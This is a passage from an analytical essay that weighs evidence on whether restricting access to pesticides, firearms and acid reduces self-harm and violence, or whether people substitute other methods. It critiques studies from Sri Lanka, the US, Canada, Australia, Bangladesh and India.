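Some people have no pesticide at hand and go to a shop for one. *Factors associated with purchasing pesticide from shops* (2020) tested whether a seller could recognize them, using a case-control study of 50 people who had bought a pesticide to poison themselves and 200 ordinary customers. Of the 50, 72% were drunk, not farmers, or both, compared with 2.5% of the ordinary customers. A review, *The role of alcohol use in pesticide suicide and self-harm*, reports that only 28% of the 50 were drunk. More than half of those with a warning sign were therefore sober non-farmers, whom a shopkeeper could have identified only by asking questions.

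In *Vendor-based restrictions on pesticide sales to prevent pesticide self-poisoning*, Weerasinghe, Konradsen and colleagues (2018) based a two-hour course on these signs and tried it with 28 vendors in 14 shops. The vendors learned to look for drunkenness and distress and to ask questions that any farmer could answer, such as how old the crop was. They also practised delaying a sale, for example by asking the customer to come back later or with a relative.

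Three months later the researchers interviewed 25 of the vendors. Fifteen (60%) said they had refused a customer since the training, compared with three (12%) in the three months before it. Refusals rose from 4 to 21. Most of the people refused were drunk men, which suggests that vendors found it easier to refuse someone for being drunk than for making a doubtful claim to be a farmer.

The vendors also reported hearing from their communities that they had prevented at least seven attempts. In one case, a salesman gave a young man a mild liquid fertilizer instead of a pesticide so that he would not try another shop.

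According to the study's abstract, vendors failed to recognize four customers who went on to poison themselves. But according to the detailed results, vendors missed only two of them, during busy hours. They refused the other two, who then bought a pesticide from a shop whose staff had no training, and at least one of those two died. With better training, vendors might have recognized the two they missed. The other two cases show displacement by place, which only training at the other shops could have prevented.

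The pilot shows that vendors will accept the training and say they use it. It can't show that self-poisoning fell, because it had no control group and relied on what a few vendors remembered or heard.

### The most that screening could prevent

Shop screening can only prevent poisonings in which someone buys a pesticide to poison themselves. Weerasinghe and colleagues cite Sri Lankan studies in which these were 14% to 20% of pesticide self-poisonings. Even if vendors refused every such customer and none of them got pesticide elsewhere, pesticide self-poisoning would fall by only that much. The rest involve pesticides that people already have at home or in their fields.

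The maximum share that shop screening could prevent is higher for deaths than for attempts. *Differences in the characteristics of people who purchase pesticides from shops* (Weerasinghe, Jobe and colleagues, 2023) found that people had bought the pesticide from a shop in 20.7% of attempts but 32.9% of deaths.

In the earlier formula, r would be the share of poisonings that follow a purchase multiplied by the share of those buyers whom vendors refuse. The table shows how quickly the benefit shrinks under less favorable assumptions. The last row is illustrative because nobody has measured how many refused customers find a substitute.

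| Assumption | Fall in pesticide poisonings | Fall in pesticide deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors refuse every such buyer, and nobody switches | 14% to 20% | 33% |
| Vendors refuse only buyers who are drunk or do not farm (72%) | 10% to 14% | 24% |
| As above, but half of those refused find something equally harmful | 5% to 7% | 12% |

The figures for deaths are probably too optimistic. They are based on the assumptions that the same 72% of buyers would show a warning sign and that buyers who die are no more likely to switch than buyers who survive. But Weerasinghe and colleagues found that survivors who had bought their pesticide had about three times the odds of high suicidal intent of those who had found one at home, although the interval runs from 1.0 to 8.9. A determined person is more likely to try a second shop or another method. The researchers say this makes the implications for prevention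 hard to spell out.

### The trial in 70 divisions

A larger trial should eventually show how close training can come to this ceiling. *Gatekeeper training for vendors to reduce pesticide self-poisoning in rural South Asia* (Weerasinghe, Pearson and colleagues, 2022) describes a "stepped-wedge" design, in which every area gets the training in random order, so that areas still waiting serve as a comparison. The trial covers 70 administrative divisions with about 2.7 million people, 669 pesticide shops and 1,406 vendors. The main outcome is the total number of pesticide poisonings, but the trial also counts all self-harm and all suicides, which would reveal a switch to other methods.

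The trial has to be this large because the possible effect is small. It is powered to detect an 11.5% fall in pesticide poisonings. If a fifth of poisonings follow a purchase, those cases would have to fall by 58%, and vendors would have to stop about four in five of the buyers who show a warning sign, without any of them switching. If only 14% follow a purchase, the required fall is 82%, which is more than vendors could achieve even by stopping every buyer who showed either of the two warning signs. A null result could therefore mean that screening does nothing or that its effect is too small for this trial to detect.

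Poisonings in the trial's original area were about half as common as expected, so the researchers nearly doubled the population covered. Covid lockdowns then interrupted the training. When the government banned pesticide imports in 2021, farmers stockpiled, illegal products spread and some shops closed, according to the Sri Lanka Clinical Trials Registry's *Progress Report* (2021). The researchers suspended training that August. By December they had trained 574 vendors in 22 of the 70 divisions.

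The researchers testing pesticide vendor training in rural Asia planned to finish their trial in late 2022 but do not appear to have published any results. The registry entry, *Trial of Pesticide Vendor Training to Reduce Pesticide Self-poisoning in Rural Asia* (2019), still lists the trial as recruiting, but nobody has updated it since January 2022. In July 2024 the researchers published *Exploring fidelity of enactment in a cluster randomised controlled trial* (2024), a plan to study how far trained vendors use what they learned.

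The import ban will complicate any result. Stockpiling moves pesticides from shops to homes, where a trained vendor has no influence. The disruption also came partway through the rollout. In a stepped-wedge trial, the periods with training come later, on average, than the periods without it, so other changes over time can look like effects of the training. The researchers plan to adjust for trends over time, but this is harder when a shock affects some divisions more than others.

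### When screening can work

Screening works best when most people have to go to a seller to get the means. The seller also has to be able to recognize the risk, and visible signs are less reliable than the case-control study *Factors associated with purchasing pesticide from shops* first suggests. In its sample, 93% of the drunk buyers and 88% of the non-farmers had bought the pesticide to poison themselves, but the sample was chosen so that one person in five had done so. If only one customer in 1,000 at a shop were at risk, the two signs would pick out about 35 legitimate customers for every person at risk.

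That may be acceptable if the only burden is answering a few questions, but the pilot did not ask customers what they thought. Rural vendors had an advantage because they knew most of their customers personally. Most customers in the urban shops were strangers, and both people the vendors missed had come to urban shops. User checks at cloning companies are closer to the urban case, since the company usually knows its customers only by what they submit.

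Sellers also have to keep applying the rule, even though they rarely meet anyone it is meant to stop. At the trial area's poisoning rate, if a fifth of cases follow a purchase, each shop would see roughly one such customer a year. A vendor could easily stop asking questions long before that customer arrives. The researchers therefore send monthly reminders for the first six months, and they keep looking for new shops and staff because turnover is high. Official rules do not guarantee compliance either, as half of the vendors in the pilot had never taken the government's compulsory course.

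Bans place fewer demands on sellers and families, which may help explain their better record than licensing. They also remove the most dangerous products. Locked storage and shop screening leave those products on sale, so someone who finds the key or tries a second shop faces the same risk of dying as before. *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024), a study of 79,780 hospital patients, found that the case fatality of pesticide poisoning fell by 67% after the country's bans on highly hazardous products.

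## Firearm laws and the question of substitution

The pesticide studies concern people who harm themselves. People also use firearms to kill others, so studies of gun laws can test whether restriction can stop people who mean to hurt others, as most people who misuse cloning tools do.

### Homicides by other weapons

RAND, a US nonprofit research organization, led a meta-analysis that pooled 60 estimates from 16 studies of gun laws. It concluded that a law preventing 100 firearm homicides should prevent 99 homicides in all, an offset of 1%. The evidence on suicide was too limited for a similar estimate.

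The offset here is the fall in firearm homicides minus the fall in all homicides, divided by the fall in firearm homicides. As with coal gas, death counts give only the product s × h, which is about 0.01. The share of attackers who switch could be much higher than that if many who turned to knives did not kill their victims.

The figure of 99 in 100 is also less precise than it sounds. Suppose a state has 400 firearm homicides and 100 others a year, and a law prevents 20 of the firearm homicides. Chance alone can easily move the other count by 10 from one year to the next. A rise of 10 would look like a 50% offset, and a fall of 10 would look like an extra benefit of the same size. Pooling averages out some of this noise, but the 60 estimates came from only 16 studies, so they are not all independent. An average across many laws can also hide a larger offset for one of them. The result is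 still good evidence that other weapons do not cancel most of the benefit, though it is too imprecise to show that the offset is exactly 1%.

A separate RAND analysis, *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024), also found no meaningful offset from other methods for either homicide or suicide. The percentage effects on all homicides and all suicides were somewhat smaller than those on firearm deaths but, as with pesticides in India, that would happen even if nobody switched methods, because guns account for only some of the deaths. According to Psychiatric News, 7.9 of the 13.7 suicides per 100,000 Americans in 2024 involved firearms.

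### Which gun laws have good evidence

In January 2026, RAND published the last scheduled edition of its review of gun policy research (RAND, 2026). It covers 18 types of policy and 207 studies, up from 67 studies in the first edition. RAND rates the evidence for each effect of each policy as supportive (the highest rating), moderate, limited or inconclusive.

In *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023), RAND rated the evidence for secure storage laws meant to keep guns from children as supportive. In *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020), RAND gave the same rating to evidence linking "stand-your-ground" laws, which widen the right to use lethal force in self-defense, to more firearm homicides. In 2023 RAND found moderate evidence that background checks on private sales reduce total homicides and that a minimum purchase age of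 21 reduces suicide among young people.

In the 2026 edition, RAND raised its confidence that permit-to-purchase laws may reduce both firearm homicides and total homicides. We Are The Mighty, a military news site, reports that RAND still rates the evidence as limited for both these laws and court orders that remove guns from people in crisis.

The evidence on most other combinations of policy and outcome remains inconclusive, and The Trace (2024) reported that few of them rose above that rating in 2024. An inconclusive rating means that the studies are too weak or contradictory to show whether a law has an effect, which is different from finding that it has none. RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* explains that such ratings are common because there are only 50 states to compare and because homicides and mass shootings are statistically rare. Small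 studies of rare events often miss real effects, and when they do find a significant effect, they tend to exaggerate it.

Schell and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by estimating the effects of related laws together. They examined how each state's firearm death rate changed in the five years after a law took effect, adjusting for 28 state characteristics such as gun ownership and violent crime. The table gives their central estimates, with the model's probability that the policy reduced deaths in parentheses.

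| Policy | Firearm suicides | Firearm homicides |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks | −4% (84%) | +7% (17%) |
| Minimum age | −6% (93%) | −4% (71%) |
| Waiting periods | −2% (71%) | −1% (53%) |
| All three limits on purchase and possession | −12% (98%) | +2% (41%) |
| Secure storage to prevent child access | −2% (80%) | −9% (97%) |
| Storage laws, with no stand-your-ground law and limits on carrying guns | −8% (92%) | −20% (99%) |
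| Most restrictive set of laws compared with the most permissive | −19% (99%) | −19% (93%) |

Limits on buying guns seem to reduce suicide but not homicide. Limits on how people store, carry and use guns seem to reduce homicide more. Someone buying a gun in a suicidal crisis may have no other gun, so a delay or refusal can matter a lot. A person who wants a gun for crime may be able to get one from a friend or an illegal seller.

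However, Schell and colleagues' background check result does not fit well with RAND's moderate rating for checks on private sales. They combined those checks with checks by licensed dealers, which may explain part of the difference. The disagreement is a reason to treat any single estimate cautiously.

### Licensing buyers

A permit-to-purchase law requires people to get a permit before they buy a gun. Schell and colleagues did not include these laws in their analysis, so their weak homicide result for purchase rules does not contradict RAND's greater confidence in permit laws.

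A Tufts University study by Michael Siegel compared gun permits with background checks alone from 1976 to 2022. According to TheGunMag, a magazine published by a gun-rights group, the study found that shooting deaths fell by between 2% and 32% in the seven states that introduced permits, while firearm homicide changed little in the 12 that introduced universal background checks without permits. The low end of the range for permits is close to no effect. Gun-rights activists object that a permit turns a constitutional right into a privilege the government can regulate.

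Permit requirements may also benefit neighboring states. *Association of State-Level Firearm-Related Deaths With Firearm Laws in Neighboring States* (Liu, Siegel and Sen, 2022) examined 48 states from 2000 to 2019. A permit requirement covering all firearms was associated with fewer firearm deaths and homicides in nearby states. If permits caused this, it would be a diffusion of benefits rather than displacement by place, perhaps because fewer guns cross the border. But the states differ in many other ways, so the study can't establish that permits were the cause.

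In October 1990, Norway began requiring a police permit for shotguns, as it already did for other firearms. Applicants had to give a reason for wanting the gun, and the police registered it. Gjertsen, Leenaars and Vollrath (2013), in *Mixed Impact of Firearms Restrictions on Fatal Firearm Injuries in Males*, linked the rule to fewer firearm suicides among men, including those aged 15 to 34.

The annual counts from Gjertsen and his co-authors also show no sign of a large switch to other methods. Between 1988–1990 and 2007–2009, firearm suicides among men fell from an average of 180 a year to 80, and suicides by other methods fell from 313 to 287. It is harder to tell how much of the fall in firearm suicides the permit rule caused, because they had peaked in 1988, two years before the rule. The researchers could not show that hunter training or a law on gun cabinets reduced deaths, but they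 treat those results as inconclusive.

### Locking guns away

Gun storage laws have a better record than the locked pesticide containers in the Sri Lankan trial. One likely reason is that child access laws are mainly meant to keep guns from young people who do not own them, whereas many of the Sri Lankans at risk had their own key to the container.

The estimates by Schell and colleagues only partly fit this explanation. The small fall in firearm suicides among people of all ages makes sense, since a lock does little to stop an adult owner. The 9% fall in firearm homicides is harder to explain, because children commit few of them. Locked guns may be harder to steal or to grab in a family quarrel. The laws may also have coincided with some other change that the model did not capture.

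### Removing guns from people in crisis

Permits and gun locks do little to protect someone who already owns a gun and becomes suicidal. Extreme risk protection order laws, often called red flag laws, address this case by letting police officers, and in some states relatives or clinicians, ask a court to remove a person's firearms temporarily. Connecticut passed the first such law in 1999, and 21 states and the District of Columbia had one by February 2025.

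Earlier studies of these laws disagreed, partly because states often passed several gun laws at once. Brown, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Risk Protection Orders and Firearm and Nonfirearm Suicides in the US*, tried to isolate the orders' effect. They chose Massachusetts, New Jersey, New Mexico and Rhode Island, which each passed an extreme risk protection order law between 2018 and 2020 and no other gun law in the same year or the next. They compared suicide rates in these states' counties with those in eight states that passed no gun laws from 2016 to 2022. The table gives the estimated change in suicides per 100,000 people, with 95% intervals.

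| Time since the law passed | Firearm suicides | Other suicides |
|---|---|---|
| Same year | −0.14 (−1.24 to 0.96) | +0.41 (−1.12 to 1.94) |
| One year | −3.79 (−6.74 to −0.83) | −2.45 (−6.84 to 1.93) |
| Two years | −0.40 (−6.12 to 5.31) | +1.93 (−10.30 to 14.17) |
| Three years | −0.89 (−3.94 to 2.16) | +2.46 (−1.74 to 6.66) |
| Four years | −2.47 (−5.78 to 0.85) | +8.08 (3.03 to 13.14) |
| *Average rate in the four states, 2012–2022* | *2.1* | *6.7* |

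Brown and colleagues base their conclusion on the one-year row because the states began passing other gun laws after the first year. They multiply the reduction of 3.79 firearm suicides per 100,000 people by the four states' population of 17.8 million to get 675 firearm suicides prevented. They find no measurable rise in suicide by other methods.

This effect is too large to be credible. The average rate of firearm suicide in these counties was 2.1 per 100,000, or about 370 deaths a year. The laws could have prevented 675 deaths in a year only if at least that many people would have died without them, which is nearly double the average. Even the smallest effect in the interval, 0.83 per 100,000, is 40% of the average rate. The laws may well have prevented some suicides, but this estimate looks like the exaggeration RAND warns about when data are sparse.

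Research on individual orders provides another check on the figure of 675 suicides prevented. In *Suicide Prevention Effects of Extreme Risk Protection Order Laws in Four States*, Swanson, Zeoli and colleagues (2024) estimated that preventing one suicide takes 17 to 23 orders. At that rate, preventing 675 would take about 11,500 to 15,500 orders, but their data included only 2,850 people whose orders documented a concern about suicide.

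The result for non-firearm suicides is also weaker evidence about substitution than it seems. The one-year interval includes a rise of 1.93 per 100,000, which would offset half of the estimated fall in firearm suicides and would outweigh the fall if its true size was only 0.83. The interval also includes a fall of 6.84, which is slightly more than the average rate of all non-firearm suicide in these counties. Data this imprecise are compatible with no switching, with a great deal of it, and with effects that could not have happened, so "no significant increase" means only that the study couldn't detect one.

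The large rise in year four does not prove that people switched methods, either. The estimate comes only from Massachusetts and Rhode Island, the two of the four states whose laws were that old by 2022. At 8.08 per 100,000, the rise is also several times the average rate of firearm suicide, so there were too few potential gun deaths for switching to produce it. More likely, the model's estimates are unstable in both directions.

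The study by Swanson and colleagues handles substitution better because it follows the people subject to orders. The researchers matched these people to death records and identified the method used in each suicide. They then used the case fatality of each method to estimate how many attempts lay behind the deaths, and compared this with what they would have expected without the orders. The deaths counted include those of people who lost access to a gun and died by another method. But the result depends on how often the researchers assume gun owners who attempt suicide would use a gun, so the study gives two estimates.

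The evidence from California is weaker. Brown and colleagues cite an earlier study that found no effect on suicide when it compared the state with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unaffected places used to estimate what would have happened without the law. *Extreme risk protection order policies and suicide risk among handgun owners* used records of more than 38 million registered voters and estimated 4.2 fewer suicides per 100,000 handgun owners. The interval around that estimate runs from 9.7 fewer to 1.25 more, so the result suggests a modest benefit but does not rule out no effect.

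Protection orders work only if somebody notices the danger and asks a court to act. This keeps the burden on other gun owners low, but it also keeps r, the share of harmful uses blocked, small.

### Canada and the switch to hanging

Substitution could undo much of what gun laws achieve against suicide, because hanging is about as deadly as shooting. *Effect of firearms legislation on suicide and homicide in Canada* (Langmann, 2020) cites case fatality rates of 82% for hanging and 83% for firearms, so h is close to 1.

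In 1991, Canada added safety training, reference checks, a waiting period and safe storage rules to its gun laws. It added a psychological questionnaire for applicants in 1994 and required every owner to have a license from 2001. Langmann examined deaths from 1981 to 2016 and found that the laws had no overall benefit in reducing suicide or homicide.

The rates for men look like partial substitution. Firearm suicides fell from 8.74 to 3.04 per 100,000 between 1981 and 2016, while hangings rose from 5.12 to 8.22. If every additional hanging replaced a firearm suicide, substitution offset 54% of the fall in firearm suicides. Among women, though, firearm suicides fell by 0.60 per 100,000 while hangings rose by twice as much, 1.21. Switching from guns can't explain all of that rise, so something else was making hanging more common, and it probably affected men too.

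Langmann's stronger claim is that men over 45 switched methods completely after the laws changed. The evidence comes from a model that compares firearm suicides with hangings. This is a poor comparison because anyone who switches from firearms to hanging moves from one group into the other.

Langmann's figures for men aged 45 to 59 are evidence that the law had little effect on the trend in firearm suicide, not that it worked and people then switched to hanging. After 1991, the yearly trend in hanging rose by about 5 percentage points, while the trend in firearm suicide fell by about 6 points relative to hanging. Langmann takes the fact that these nearly cancel out as a sign of complete substitution. But the second figure is already relative to the first, so adding them gives the change in the firearm trend itself, which was close to zero. Firearm suicides in this group kept falling at roughly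 their earlier pace while hangings rose.

A further test supports this reading. Langmann compared firearm suicides among older men with suicides by other methods instead of hanging, and found no fall linked to the laws. Langmann accepts that something unrelated to legislation may have caused the shift to hanging.

Other Canadian studies still give reason to take substitution seriously. *A critical Response to "How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality"* (Langmann, 2025) cites a systematic review by Bennett and colleagues of 11 studies of Canadian gun laws and suicide. Nine found a benefit for firearm suicide, but seven found signs of a switch to other methods. One study of people aged 15 to 19 found that the share of suicides involving guns fell from 60% to 22%, while the share by hanging rose from 20% to 60% and the total suicide rate did not change.

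Here too, a rise in suicides by one method does not always mean that people switched from another. On a First Nations reserve in Quebec, firearm suicides fell by 2.7 per 100,000 after the 1991 law, but suicides by other methods rose by 5.0. Because the rise was larger than the fall, at least some of it must have had another cause.

Studies of gun ownership and suicide have produced conflicting results. RAND reports that household gun ownership is associated with 60% of the variation in suicide rates between American states. If everyone without a gun used an equally lethal method instead, gun ownership would not affect the total number of suicides. Langmann found no significant link between gun licenses and suicide rates across Canadian provinces. However, that analysis covered only six years and adjusted for fixed differences between provinces, so it relied on small changes in the number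 of license holders.

### Australia's 1996 reform

Australia restricted semi-automatic rifles and shotguns nationwide in 1996 and removed about 650,000 guns from private owners. Langmann wrote the 2025 critique in response to *How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality internationally* (Greenberg and colleagues, 2024). That review of 202 articles described nearly all the Australian studies as finding lower death rates. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* also names Australia as a country where a combination of laws reduced firearm deaths.

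The individual studies, as Langmann describes them, are much less uniform:

- Chapman and colleagues, in 2006 and 2016, found that firearm suicides fell after the reform, but suicides by other methods fell as well. They found no significant effect on firearm homicide.
- Klieve and Barnes, in 2009, found that firearm suicides in Queensland fell while hangings rose. They attributed the change mainly to social and cultural attitudes.
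- Gilmour and colleagues, in 2018, compared firearm deaths with a control series and found no effect on suicide or homicide in any age group. Langmann considers this the strongest study.
- Lee and Suardi, in 2008, also found no effect on either.

Langmann is right that a general fall in suicide makes it hard to credit the gun law, but the same fall is evidence against a large switch to other methods. The studies by Chapman and colleagues do not establish what caused the fall, and they provide little evidence of substitution, though the Queensland study suggests that some occurred.

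The disagreement is hard to settle because the reform applied to the whole country, leaving no unaffected Australian state for comparison. Researchers have to project earlier trends forward or compare guns with other methods, and both approaches had problems in Sri Lanka and Canada. Langmann also wrote several of the Canadian studies that the critique treats as the most rigorous, so its ranking of studies is not neutral, though its criticisms may still be valid.

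Supporters of the reform often point to mass shootings. Chapman and colleagues counted 13 with at least five deaths from 1979 to 1996 and none from then until 2013. Langmann replies that six of the 13 were sprees that an attacker could have carried out with any type of gun. In five of the other seven, the attacker used a gun that the reform left legal. The reform therefore left room for substitution among firearms, much as Sri Lanka's first bans left other toxic pesticides on sale. But attackers who could have used a legal gun might not have done so, and such attacks are too rare to settle the question.

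### Home-made guns

Permits and background checks depend on a seller, and protection orders work best when the authorities know what a person owns. Home-made guns weaken both kinds of control. For years, Americans could buy kits of parts without a background check and assemble them into guns with no serial number. People can also make some parts themselves from digital files.

American police sent about 1,600 ghost guns to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. In August 2022, a Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives rule began treating many of the kits used to make them as firearms, so commercial sellers needed a license and had to add serial numbers and check buyers' backgrounds. The bureau's count still rose, to about 27,500 in 2023.

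Growth slowed from roughly 85% a year before 2021 to roughly 20% a year afterwards. This is consistent with the rule having some effect, but the evidence is weak because very fast growth rarely lasts and the count depends on how many guns police recognize and submit. Guns assembled before the rule also remained in circulation, as old pesticide containers did in Sri Lankan homes.

Manufacturers and gun owners challenged the rule in court. The Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two in March 2025, holding that the bureau may regulate at least some kits as firearms. The figures end in 2023, so they can't show whether the ruling reduced the number of home-made guns.

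The ruling lets the government regulate kit sellers, but it does little about digital files. The government can require a check each time a seller ships a kit, whereas a file, like a downloaded AI model, can pass from one person to another without a regulated sale. If more people switch from kits to files, the rule could become less effective.

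## Acid control laws in Bangladesh, India, Cambodia and Britain

A government can't easily ban strong acids, because dyers, jewelers, battery makers and fertilizer plants use them. According to UNFPA, the United Nations population agency, enough acid for an attack once cost less than a dollar in Bangladesh. Cloning tools also have many lawful uses, and people misuse them in a similar way. Acid attackers usually target a particular person, often a partner who has left or a woman who has refused a proposal, and try to ruin that person's face. Human Rights Watch reported in 2020 that the vast majority of attacks in Bangladesh were by men on women or girls they knew.

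### Bangladesh's two laws of 2002

Bangladesh passed two acid laws in 2002, under pressure from survivors and women's organizations. One of them, the Acid Control Act, deals with supply. According to the Avon Global Center for Women and Justice's *Combating Acid Violence in Bangladesh, India, and Cambodia* (2011), it requires a license from everyone who produces, imports, distributes or uses acid in business. The act also set up a national council and district councils to oversee the trade and help survivors.

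Under Bangladesh's Acid Offense Prevention Act, an attacker who kills someone, damages their sight or hearing, or disfigures their face can be sentenced to death or life imprisonment, according to The Business Standard's *Triumph over terror*. Most other injuries carry 7 to 14 years. Police have 30 days to investigate, and special tribunals have about 90 days to try the case. The law also restricts bail and bans out-of-court settlements, because attackers often threaten victims into dropping charges.

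Enforcement of the licensing law has been weak. The Avon Global Center found that many businesses used acid without a license. In *Acid attacks ebbed but never stopped in Bangladesh* (2020), a bdnews24.com news report, an official who had led raids on acid shops described unlicensed sellers and licensed ones who falsified their stock records. One trader said that small shops in remote areas would sell to anyone who paid an extra 200 taka, about $2.40. Inspectors have many sellers to watch, as the merchants' association has more than 26,000 members. The national council is supposed to meet every three months, but activists told Human Rights Watch in July 2019 that it had not met for three years.

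Children can evidently get acid too. In April 2025, five boys aged 14 to 16 confessed to murdering a girl and using acid to hide her identity. The Acid Survivors Foundation, a Bangladeshi charity that treats survivors, described the case in *Hospital Care for 350 Acid Victims in Bangladesh* (2025) as evidence of a gap in acid control.

### How far attacks fell

The Foundation has kept the main count of acid violence since 1999. Its figures peaked in 2002, but published accounts of that peak differ because some count attacks and others count the people injured. Women's eNews' *Bangladesh Praised for Reducing Acid Attacks* gives 367 attacks, while Prothom Alo's *Acid violence on the rise, authorities pay no heed* gives 496 people. The bdnews24.com report also gives a count of people, 494, but calls it a number of incidents.

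Mixing counts of attacks with counts of people injured can exaggerate the fall. The Express Tribune's *Tough laws sharply reduce Bangladesh acid attacks on women* (2019) compared eight attacks in part of 2019 with 494 cases in 2002. For the whole of 2019, the Foundation recorded 19 attacks that injured 21 people. Attacks still fell by 95% between 2002 and 2019, and the number of people injured fell by 96%.

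In the table below, the Foundation's series ends in 2023. The later figures come from Ain o Salish Kendra, a legal rights organization that collects newspaper reports of attacks on women and girls. They appear in *Violence against women and girls*, from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), and in Ain o Salish Kendra's *Violence Against Women January- December 2025* (2025) and *Violence Against Women Jan- May 2026* (2026).

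| Year | Attacks | People injured |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | not given | 168 |
| 2002 | 367 | 496 |
| 2009 | 116 | not given |
| 2018 | not given | 22 |
| 2019 | 19 | 21 |
| 2020 | not given | 22 |
| 2021 | not given | 19 |
| 2022 | not given | 27 |
| 2023 | probably 13 | probably 16 |
| *2024, women only* | not given | 14 |
| *2025, women and girls only* | not given | 8 |
| *January to May 2026, women and girls only* | not given | 3 |

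The 2023 row is uncertain. The Business Standard gives a figure of 13 without saying what it counts, and its total of 3,886 survivors from 1999 to 2023 is 16 more than Prothom Alo's total to the end of 2022.

The numbers since 2024 are low partly because the source changed. The Foundation's *Global Giving Report 2025* (2025) lists four attacks in April to June 2025 and four in July to September. Ain o Salish Kendra found eight in the whole year.

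The Foundation's running total of attacks is also unreliable, so the yearly figures are safer to use. The total stood at 3,422 by late 2020. If that were right, at least 1,056 attacks would have happened after 2009, since there were 2,198 from 2000 to 2009 and no more than 168 in 1999. But the number of people injured rose by only about 800 over roughly the same period, from 3,000 to 3,802, and there can't have been more attacks than victims.

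### Sales control, punishment and campaigning

This fall is hard to attribute to the licensing law alone. Attacks peaked in the year the law passed, but harsher penalties and a national campaign began at the same time. The Foundation and its partners held awareness campaigns in markets in the worst-affected areas, and newspapers such as Prothom Alo and The Daily Star followed individual cases. The Business Standard calls the market campaigns the most effective of the Foundation's initiatives, but offers no comparison to support this. Attacks in those areas might have fallen anyway, because places chosen for unusually high numbers tend to have lower ones later.

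The number of people injured nationally tripled between 1999, when the count began, and the peak in 2002. Some of that increase may have come from a new charity hearing about more cases. This could make the later fall look somewhat larger than it was, but it can't explain a drop of 95%.

The pace of the decline gives little support to any one explanation. Attacks fell by an average of about 15% a year from 2002 to 2009 and about 17% a year from 2009 to 2019. If licensing had quickly cut off most attackers' supply, attacks should have fallen sharply and then levelled off. A steady decline over 17 years looks more like the result of gradually tightening enforcement or slowly changing attitudes.

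Few attacks led to convictions. The 2,198 attacks reported from 2000 to 2009 resulted in 439 convictions, or one for every five attacks. The bdnews24.com report gives a lower rate, with convictions in 199 of 2,169 cases from 2002 to 2019, or 9%. The first figure may count each person convicted, while the second counts cases. Human Rights Watch found that the rate had fallen to about 3% in the last five years for which police released data.

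Attacks did not fall more slowly as conviction became less likely, which suggests that the likelihood of conviction was not the main deterrent. Punishment may still have had some effect. Courts passed at least 14 death sentences, which could frighten potential attackers even though the state had carried out none of them by 2020. Being arrested and held without bail is also a penalty, at least where police apply the rule, but in one 2020 case the suspects were out on bail six days after their arrest.

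The weak conviction record makes campaigning and press attention more plausible as causes of the decline in attacks. It doesn't strengthen the case for sales control, because officials enforced the licensing law poorly too. Pakistan is a rough comparison. Acid Survivors Trust International, a British charity, reports that attacks there fell by half after 2014, although the authorities rarely enforced the law against acid throwing.

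A general decline in violence against women is a less likely explanation. In national surveys cited by the EU agency, the share of Bangladeshi women who had experienced any form of violence barely changed, from 73% in 2015 to 70% in 2024. The cause of the fall in acid attacks was therefore probably specific to acid, but the licensing law, the special penalties and the campaign all targeted acid, so the surveys can't show which of them reduced attacks.

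These surveys also can't show whether would-be attackers turned to other kinds of violence, because the national percentages would not have visibly changed even if several hundred men a year had beaten, stabbed or burned their victims instead of using acid. The Foundation's count includes at least some attacks with other corrosives, such as a 2025 case in which a man forced a product called Damfix into his wife's mouth. So it would capture some switching from acid to other chemicals, but would miss switching to weapons such as knives.

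To separate the effect of sales control from the other causes, researchers would need places that had one without the others. Both laws took effect across Bangladesh in the same year, so researchers cannot simply compare districts with and without them. They could compare districts where officials began inspecting sellers at different times, if records of those inspections survive. A synthetic control built from neighboring countries would need reliable counts from before 2002, and the Avon Global Center notes that governments in the region did not keep official counts. Any government that restricts cloning tools and creates a new criminal offense at the same time will make the results just as hard to interpret.

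### Does more acid mean more attacks?

The case for licensing acid depends on the idea that easier access leads to more attacks. In 2011 the Avon Global Center reported that attacks were more common where factories used acid. *Socioeconomic determinants of acid attacks against women in Bangladesh* (*Burns*, 2025) tested the link with a regression across districts, using media reports of 625 attacks with 836 victims between 2005 and 2023. Attacks on women were more common where acid was more available and where traditional gender norms were stronger.

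The study used the number of textile factories in each district as a proxy for acid availability. This makes some sense because dyeing uses acid, which workers might take home and local traders might stock for the factories. But jewelers, battery shops and other small sellers also supply acid, and buyers can travel to another district. If the resulting errors are random, they will tend to make any real link between acid availability and attacks look weaker than it is.

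Other problems could create a link where none exists. Industrial districts differ from rural ones in income, migration and family life, and the study's measures of gender norms may not capture all of this. One of those measures is the presence of garment factories, which are probably in many of the same places as textile factories. With only 64 districts in the country, a regression can't easily separate their effects.

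Newspaper coverage is the most worrying source of error. Attacks fell steadily to 116 in 2009, so there were at least 580 in the five years from 2005 to 2009. That leaves at most 45 of the study's 625 attacks for the following 14 years, yet The Business Standard reports more than 100 in 2011 alone, so the study's data clearly miss many attacks. If newspapers report more fully from industrial districts than from remote ones, uneven coverage could explain some or all of the apparent effect of textile factories.

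The study therefore modestly supports the idea that supply matters, but it does not evaluate the licensing law, because all of its data come from after 2002 and it compares places rather than periods. Its authors believe it is the first quantitative study of the socioeconomic causes of acid attacks to use representative data, which shows how little statistical work the field had produced more than two decades after Bangladesh passed its laws.

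### India's rules for shops

India's Supreme Court ordered controls on retail acid sales in July 2013. Shops had to see a buyer's photo identification, ask what the acid was for and record the sale. They could not sell to anyone under 18. These rules resemble the screening of gun buyers, except that the shopkeeper does the checking.

The effect of these rules is even harder to isolate than the effect of Bangladesh's licensing law. Earlier in 2013, India's parliament had made acid attacks a separate offense with a minimum sentence of ten years. Before then, police had no separate category for them, so there are no comparable official figures from before the sales rules.

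Statista's *Number of acid attack cases investigated by the police across India* (2023), which uses official crime data, gives 202 attacks reported in 2022. Its headline figure of 296 includes 94 investigations carried over from the previous year. The Avon Global Center's search of Indian newspapers found 153 attacks from January 2002 to October 2010, or about 17 a year. Police records include many cases that newspapers don't report, so the difference between these counts doesn't show that attacks increased twelvefold.

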